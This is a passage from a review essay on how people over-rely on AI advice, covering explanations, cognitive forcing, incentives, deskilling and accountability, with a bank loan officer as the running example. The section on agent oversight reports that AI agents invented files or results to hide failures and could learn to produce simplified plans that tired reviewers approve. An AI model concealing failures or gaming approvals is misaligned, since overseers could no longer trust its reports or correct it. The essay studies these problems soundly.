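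The result for the logic questions is firmer, with good evidence that GPT-5's prose made people more accurate and weaker evidence that it helped them catch errors. The students who read the prose were the only group to beat the machine's own 60 per cent, and their lead in accuracy over each of the other groups was statistically significant. They got 48 more answers right out of 200 than the students who saw only the answer, 32 by agreeing with correct answers and 16 by correcting wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues also report a significant difference in recovery, but the test statistic they give is identical to the one for accuracy, which looks like a slip. A chi-squared test on the recovery counts, treating every answer as independent, gives p of about .07.

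Probabilities were no help on the logic questions, where GPT-5 was often almost certain of its wrong answers.

### Screening proposals with and without a rationale

Unlike the students, people who screen business proposals usually can't find out afterwards whether they were right, and a persuasive paragraph may have more influence on them.

MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, let researchers test this on 48 real submissions to its 2024 health equity challenge. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report the experiment, which Wright described, in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should go on to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-reject recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. An earlier working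 paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts connected with MIT Solve, and that the researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of the three conditions.

People who read GPT-4's rationale followed its recommendations more than people who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better. The 2025 abstract reports that both groups made better decisions than people who worked alone. In the newer version that Wright quotes, bare recommendations improved decisions but narrative explanations did not, so, as with the puzzles, it matters which version a summary relies on.

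"Better" here means closer to the verdicts of an expert panel, which had four members according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone. The correct verdict on a young venture is not known, so a screener who disagreed with the panel may sometimes have been right. Okoone also reports that evaluators in both AI groups agreed with GPT-4 about 75 per cent of the time, while those who worked alone matched its verdict 54 per cent of the time. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without any advice.

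The rationale did harm mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Evaluators who read its reasons turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. A funder loses little by reading an extra weak proposal at this stage, but a good venture that it rejects may never apply again.

In the working paper, when GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if they could read its rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. Experts and other evaluators responded in much the same way. Mouse records also showed that people who clicked more while considering an objective reason for rejection were more likely to override it, especially if they had the rationale. The clicking may not have caused the overriding, since people who already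 doubted the advice would have looked harder. But the pattern is what one would expect if people can check stated facts but not stated opinions.

### What readers take as signs of quality

Readers who can't check an explanation's content may judge it by its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between people's estimates and its actual accuracy. A bank that wants its officers to notice weak cases could therefore include words like "probably" in the explanations when the model's confidence warrants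 them, provided that this confidence helps predict whether the model is correct.

Someone who wants to mislead people can exploit the same trust. Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, showed people news headlines with a model's verdict. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, and more than a wrong verdict with no explanation. Deceptive explanations were less convincing when their logic was invalid, so people did pay some attention to the reasoning, but checking the logic doesn't expose a valid argument from false premises.

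In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for features that help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants wanted sources and became suspicious when the model contradicted itself. In a larger experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions using prepared responses attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it linked to sources.

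| What the response included | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Sources | People relied on it more, though the effect was smaller | People relied on it less |
| An explanation that contradicted itself | – | People relied on it less, even compared with no explanation |

Only sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones. The finding about contradictions is based on three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had arisen naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Explanations and sources each made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

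Relying more on every answer can be worthwhile when the system is usually right. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students used a diagnostic system that was right in 73 per cent of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. The loss would have had to reach about 17 points in the remaining 27 per cent of cases to cancel the gain. Even a smaller loss could matter more to patients if the errors the students accepted were the dangerous ones.

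### Prose that a reader can check

A written explanation seems most useful when readers can check it against something in front of them. Each step of an argument about a logic question refers to sentences on the same page, but to check a verbal account of a visual puzzle, readers have to turn the words back into shapes and positions. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer verifiable. Cohen and colleagues likewise suggest that the match between words and task may matter, but their experiments also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were, so the results don't show which of these produced the contrast.

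For the plumber's loan, the officer can't check a rationale such as "her cash flow looks fragile", but he can confirm "three direct debits bounced in March" in a few seconds if it links to the line in her bank statement. He may find that one customer's late payment caused all three. The link only helps if he opens it, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on sources. They also cite evidence that search tools built on language models often give sources that don't support the tools' statements, so a link alone doesn't show that a claim is supported.

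Checking every sentence still won't reveal what the rationale leaves out, such as the plumber's maintenance contract.

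## Designs that make people think before they accept advice

If a loan officer has to decide on the plumber's loan before he sees her score, he has to think about her case and may remember the maintenance contract. Some designs encourage this by changing the timing or amount of the advice, and others by paying people to think.

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

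### Answering first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing another ingredient.

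Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people either recorded their own answer before the advice appeared, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
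| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers on meals the AI got wrong, but people without an AI still did much better on those meals. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Forcing did not improve accuracy overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those should have added almost 5 points to the total. The total rose by only 1 point, which implies that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing apparently led people to reject some good advice as well as bad. If the same rates held for other machines, forcing would improve accuracy only when the machine was right less than about 79 per cent of the time. A bank with an 80 per cent model would gain no accuracy on average, but it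 might still want forcing if the mistakes prevented would cost more than the mistakes caused.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off, in which people did best on the cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation across participants, and the differences in average ratings were small and not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, liking averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without. The delay is a more obvious drawback, since 30 seconds on each of forty files adds up to 20 minutes.

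The paper also reports that forcing mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of these people who got both ingredients right from 2 to 11 per cent, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others. But the share who got the ingredient to remove right rose by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 per cent among those with a high need for cognition and from 9 to 26 per cent among the others. The evidence that forcing widens the gap between the groups is therefore weak.

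### Leaving some of the reasoning to the reader

A partial explanation gives some of the reasons and leaves the reader to work out the rest. A loan officer might learn that three of a plumber's direct debits bounced in March, but have to judge what that means for the loan. De Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that partial explanations can reduce over-reliance.

A system can also turn its explanation into a question. It could ask whether three bounced payments mean the plumber can't afford the loan, instead of stating that they do. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues tried this with 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. People recognised more of the invalid statements when the system asked questions than when it explained its verdict or gave no help. The system in that experiment was always correct, so we don't know whether a question based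 on a wrong verdict would mislead people less than a wrong explanation does.

### Explaining against the likely mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predicted what people would choose without help and explained why the machine's choice was better. An ordinary explanation, by contrast, lists the reasons for the machine's choice, including those the reader already knows.

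Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that it recommended pilates, which does more for flexibility.

To produce this, the researchers fitted one model to an exercise scientist's rankings and another to the unaided choices of people online. The first model supplied the recommendation and the second supplied the likely mistake. For each feature, such as intensity or flexibility, the program then calculated

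difference = expert's weight × (fit of recommended exercise − fit of likely choice).

A positive difference was a reason for the recommendation, and a negative one was a reason for the likely choice. The explanation left out features with no difference, and GPT-4 turned the result into prose.

The experiment's 628 participants answered 14 questions with or without the AI, then five more without it. The scores below are adjusted for how well they did on five questions at the start.

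| Support on the 14 questions | Right afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

People who saw the predicted contrast learned significantly more than those who read ordinary explanations, and their decisions during the 14 questions were no less accurate. But the gain of eight points is less than half a question out of five, and the researchers measured it immediately afterwards. The advantage over a random contrast was only marginally significant, so it is less certain that predicting the mistake caused the gain. The comparison with no AI is also slightly unfair, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent with the AI's help but describe no such rule for people who worked without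 it.

People also felt more competent and more in control when the system contrasted its choice with a prediction of what "many people" would do than when they answered first and the system contrasted its choice with their answer.

In this experiment, the predicted answer was always wrong, even when the AI's recommendation was wrong too. In a bank, the officer's likely answer would sometimes be right, and the system would then give him reasons to abandon it. The method would also be more useful when the officer chooses among several loan sizes than when he can only approve or refuse, because with two options the alternative is obvious.

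### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, whose review of everyday explanation was discussed earlier, proposed in 2023 that systems should stop recommending answers. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person suggests a possible decision and the system supplies evidence for and against it. If the officer considered approving the plumber's loan, the system might show her steady income as evidence for approval and the bounced direct debits as evidence against. It would do the same if he considered refusing. Because the system doesn't recommend either decision, he has to weigh the evidence himself.

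Early tests are encouraging. In 2024, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues found that people given this kind of evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the machine less than people given a recommendation, though they under-relied slightly more. In an experiment in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, people who saw an explanation but no recommendation made better decisions than people without help and, unlike those who received recommendations, learned about the task. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance on a language model's wrong answers. They also cite an interactive version of Miller's proposal, which people seem to mind less than a critique of a decision they have already made.

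The main drawback is that the person has to combine the evidence, which the machine may do better. The fact-checkers described earlier overrated the evidence they had found themselves, and a list of pros and cons would not correct that. The system can also steer the officer through its choice of evidence. If it shows five points against the loan and one for it, he will probably read the list as a recommendation.

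### Paying people to think

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, treat over-reliance as a rational response to effort and reward, as the researchers behind the maze experiments did. Suppose a person earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and would pay λ to avoid the effort of solving the problem. If she is right with probability P_H and the machine with probability P_AI, she does best to accept its answer whenever

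P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 1p to her, the last term is 1/6. Someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time on her own should then accept the answer of any machine that is right at least 63 per cent of the time. A bonus of λ/P_H (here 1.25p) for each right answer she works out herself would remove the distortion. Whether the bank should pay it is a separate question, because a slightly more accurate decision may not be worth her effort.

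Researchers tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose their own from 16 options.

| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone when the AI was unsure |
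| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers, including on photographs that the AI judged better than people did. Some participants admitted choosing to judge a photograph alone, then giving the AI's answer to collect the bonus. This seems to have been most common with the flat bonus, although the data can't distinguish copying from honest agreement.

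Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, but their figures don't support this. The improvement was 0.09 standard deviations, which gives a t-statistic of about 0.5 with 60 people in each group. The paper reports 5.04, and significance requires about 2. The fall in reliance was much larger, and the same calculation supports it. The targeted bonus also increased mental workload and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay.

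### Physicians and a failing machine

In all these experiments, the machine was about as reliable at the end as at the start. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice a machine that became less reliable, and whether giving their own answer first would help them notice.

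The trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, had 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 physicians with more experience. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with pictures of the sound on screen. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96 per cent, but the researchers had set its advice to be right 90 per cent of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60, 50 and 0 per cent in the next three. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

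Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The others listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the advice and could listen again and change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed it.

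Answering first did not help the physicians. In the final block, those who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. A t-test on the reported averages and spreads gives p of about .09, so that gap could be due to chance. Over the whole trial, the two groups were about equally accurate, although the difference between them changed significantly from block to block. The trial is therefore good evidence that answering first did not protect the physicians, but only weak evidence that it made them less accurate.

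The physicians' unaided first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so they had not become worse at hearing murmurs. In the last block, however, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, which means that some physicians gave up right answers. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so every right first answer contradicted the AI's advice.

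The participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. Their confidence in their first answers had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the machine did not clearly drop until the fourth. Yet their disagreements with the machine were evidence about its accuracy. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the machine. She would disagree with it on 26 per cent of recordings in the first block and 80 per cent in the last. If she believes the machine is 96 per cent accurate, she may take those disagreements as evidence of her own mistakes. A hospital that recorded many physicians' first answers could see that they were all disagreeing with the machine more often.

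The trial's machine deteriorated much faster than most real systems would, and always in the same order. The mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret, because they may have confused people as well as warned them. The trial also had no group whose machine stayed reliable.

### Why a remedy works in one study and fails in another

The wider evidence is also mixed. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions of various kinds improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

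People can benefit from thinking first only if they can judge the case themselves. The physicians judged the heart sounds well without help, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also had to realise that their judgement was better than the machine's. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could compare the list with the photograph and notice a missing ingredient. The heart-sound system gave only a verdict, so the physicians could check it only by listening again to a sound they had already judged.

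The effect of forcing people to think also depends on the comparison group. In the meal experiment, people who saw the advice immediately could accept it while barely looking at the plate. The physicians who saw the advice first still listened to each recording before they answered. They were already examining the evidence, so forcing them to think could add less.

People may also stick to an answer once they have recorded it, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn. This can't explain the heart-sound result, because sticking to their answers would have protected the physicians in the last block, when the machine was always wrong. It also doesn't seem essential to the benefit in the meal experiment, where waiting and asking worked about as well as answering first, even though neither required a recorded answer. A bank that wants independent judgements without this risk can give disputed files to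 a second officer.

Finally, pay affects how much effort people make, even without forcing. Participants in the meal experiment received $2.50 each, and only the best performer in each batch got a bonus, so most had little to gain from careful work. Weak incentives are common in this kind of research. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI, and 41 of the 88 that described their payments mentioned no bonus. Forcing may therefore look more effective in these studies than it would be among people who already have a reason to be careful.

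But employees don't always have one. If the bank judges its officers by how many files they finish, an officer with forty waiting may type "refuse" in the first box just to see the score.

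## How repeated use changes skill and attention

An officer who types "refuse" into the first box on every file gets no practice at judging loans, and after a year he may judge them worse than before. Most of the experiments described so far could not have detected this, because each person took part in only one session. The main theory of longer-term effects comes from factories and is more than forty years old.

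### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuously, such as power stations. She describes designers who think operators are unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. They usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

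Operators usually take over from an automated system when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but they no longer practise the skills they need. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. This skill fades without use, so someone who has only watched for years may perform like a novice again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. In addition, the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

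Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer makes decisions faster and uses more factors than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

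Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to act. She suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

Suppose the bank's software improves until it makes only one serious mistake in 500 files. An officer who reviews forty files a day would see a mistake about once every two and a half working weeks. He may still recognise it if he learned the job before the software arrived. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that later generations of operators would not have, and the bank might likewise not notice the loss of skill until its older officers retired. The half-hour limit applies less well to lending, because an officer opens a new file every few minutes instead of watching a dial that rarely moves. Bainbridge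 also did not measure how much skill any group of operators had lost.

### Colonoscopies before and after an aid arrives

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such a loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of performance.

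In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because of a trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before it was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

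This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested the heavier workload might explain the fall. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

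Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with the software on, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent, though not significantly. We would expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but also if the doctors were searching less carefully and the software made up for only part of the loss.

The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the fourteen men, though the men's change could be due to chance. The best performers may have fallen most because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This does not account for the fall in the average, since the researchers did not select doctors for their high scores.

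In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation". On their account, doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may practise spotting less and attend more to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This shift becomes dangerous if the hospital does not preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and his co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

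A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than counting those that found an adenoma.

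| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Most of the inexperienced doctors' increase in the last column comes from a change in who did the examinations, rather than from learning. Three doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the final phase, and the other four doctors' rate rose only from 37 to 39 per cent. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

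The two studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using the software. The Polish doctors worked without it only on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The Polish study is the closer comparison for a bank whose scoring model crashes for an afternoon.

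### Losing attention without losing skill

People may also miss errors because they have stopped looking for them. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions for a task, the answer, or both. According to his *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), people came to rely more on formats designed for quick results, especially direct answers. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave incorrect guidance.

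The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. The cause is also uncertain, because instructions can teach people how to do a task. Those who received only answers may have lacked both a reason to look for errors and the knowledge to recognise them. Asking people for an unaided answer first helps to separate these explanations, as in the heart-sound trial, where some physicians abandoned correct answers although their unaided judgement had not declined.

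Spatola thinks that time pressure and productivity targets make the problem worse, because they make it harder for people to question the system than to accept its output. He recommends that public agencies test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after using it repeatedly. A bank that tested its officers only in their first week with the model would miss any later decline in this ability.

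### Learning from advice and feedback

Repeated use could also improve people's skill. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues described earlier, average synergy was 0.30 when people received explanations and feedback, but −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. Feedback made no clear difference when the machine gave no explanation. One plausible reason is that people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations to believe.

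The evidence for this is limited. Only 24 of the effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for the difference between the two averages runs from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that had published results for each case. Participants gradually learned to follow the better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals.

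People may learn more from a machine that makes visible mistakes than from one that seldom does. In the recruiter experiment mentioned earlier, from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with the less accurate AI learned to work with it and improved. The experiment's effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

Some colonoscopy research also suggests that people learn. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre, where detection without software did not decline after the centre introduced the software. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not improve significantly. The research team included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an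 initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with such software later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

A loan officer gets much poorer feedback than these doctors and volunteers, because loans can take years to default. The bank could give him old loans with known outcomes, ask him to decide without the model and then tell him what happened. This would work like Bainbridge's simulator and would also show whether his unaided judgement was getting worse. But it would include only people the bank had lent money to, so he could not learn from it which refusals were mistakes.

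### Approving the work of an agent

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. An agent at the bank might fetch the plumber's credit file, read her statements, email her for a missing invoice, recalculate her income and draft a refusal. The officer would approve some of these steps, or review the finished work, rather than make the decision himself.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make such oversight difficult. The user has to do her own job while judging whether the agent's actions are correct and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, and an early mistake can spread through the later steps. If the agent misreads the plumber's income in its second step, a refusal in its ninth may look reasonable. Users also have to approve so many requests that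 they stop paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue.

The paper claims more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of such systems wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. It also warns of a feedback loop. If developers treat a tired user's approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve.

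These claims have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Main evidence in the paper | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sometimes conceal failures | Tests in which agents invented files or results | How often this happens in ordinary work |
| Reviewers take shortcuts | Research on experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions | Whether they take more shortcuts over time |
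| Repeated requests dull attention | Users' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged | How many harmful actions they approve as a result |
| Long use weakens skills | Bainbridge's argument, studies of other AI tools, brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model | Whether supervising agents has the same effect |
| Training on approvals weakens oversight | Reasoning from research on chatbots that flatter users | Whether it has happened |

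The paper has direct evidence that agents can be hard to supervise, but its claim about lasting damage depends mostly on an imperfect analogy with older automation. Bainbridge's operator watched a system that seldom required intervention, whereas an agent may interrupt its user all day. Those interruptions are closer to the "proliferation of flashing red lights" that she said would confuse operators. Her point about lost practice applies better, since a developer who only reviews code gets no practice writing it.

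Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. To find out, researchers would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly over months, with and without the agent.

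The paper gives no figures on how often people approve or interrupt agents in practice. A high approval rate would not prove that people were inattentive, because most of an agent's actions may be harmless. Two reviewers with the same approval rate may also let through very different numbers of harmful actions, just as Ann and Ben followed the model equally often but differed in how well they chose when to follow it.

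Mitchell and colleagues suggest telling such reviewers apart by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many each reviewer catches. They would treat missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. The bank could reduce that risk by telling the officer immediately which errors it had planted. He would then learn what he had missed and would not blame the agent for mistakes it had not made.

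## Who answers for a joint decision

Suppose an AI agent at the bank counts a £5,000 card balance that the plumber has already paid off, and drafts a refusal. The officer has two minutes for the file and approves the draft. The plumber goes without a new van and loses a contract. She may want to know what caused the refusal, who is to blame, who will compensate her and who has to explain the decision, and each question can have a different answer.

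### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

The refusal had many causes, including the outdated balance, the agent's draft, the cut-off a manager had set and the officer's click. A person is to blame for a harm he helped cause only if he knew, or could have found out, what he was doing and could have acted differently. The officer could have checked the credit file, so he may deserve some blame, though less if his manager required him to finish each file in two minutes.

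Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if nobody was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay leaves out much of what responsibility involves.

It leaves out accountability, which Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. The officer might be accountable to his manager, and the bank to an ombudsman. If the officer gives his manager a good explanation, he has been accountable without being to blame.

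On this definition, a bank that publishes its model's error rates is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the figures and the bank doesn't have to answer questions about them. The consequences can be informal. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums even where they can't impose penalties, since they can expose a failure and leave others to act on it. A scoring model can't be the accountable actor because, although it can list factors, it has no duty to justify them and faces no consequences if the forum rejects them.

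### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise the four barriers she described: many people contribute to a system, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

Her main example of "many hands" was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Investigators found programming errors, missing hardware safety locks, inadequate testing and error messages that operators could not interpret. No one person clearly met the usual conditions for blame, because each person involved had contributed only part of the cause and often did not know about the rest.

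The problem is especially difficult when either of two mistakes alone would have caused the harm. Suppose an analyst left the paid-off balance in the plumber's data, and a manager accidentally set the cut-off so strictly that the bank would have refused her even with correct data. Each can truthfully say that avoiding his own mistake would not have changed the outcome. But both were careless, and a forum can judge each for that without deciding whose mistake caused the refusal.

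It is harder to know who should answer for a decision when each contribution is harmless alone but the combination does damage. The obvious candidate is the person whose job was to check how the parts worked together. If the bank never gave anyone that job, its managers have to answer for the omission.

When several people are responsible, they can split compensation, but they may not be able to split blame in the same way. If three people jointly owe a plumber £9,000, each can pay £3,000. But if three officers ignore the same warning, each may deserve as much blame as one officer who ignored it alone.

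Who answers for a decision doesn't have to depend on how the thinking was divided. On a US Navy ship, sailors and instruments compute the position together, but the captain answers for a grounding even if he never took a bearing. The Navy can also ask the sailor who took a bearing to explain a wrong number, but it can call the captain first without working out how much of the thinking each person did.

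### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias thought that learning machines would create a harder problem than that of many hands. *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. An operator can learn from the manual what a machine will do, so she accepts responsibility when she uses it as specified. If a candle explodes in ordinary use, we hold the manufacturer responsible instead, because the user had no reason to expect it.

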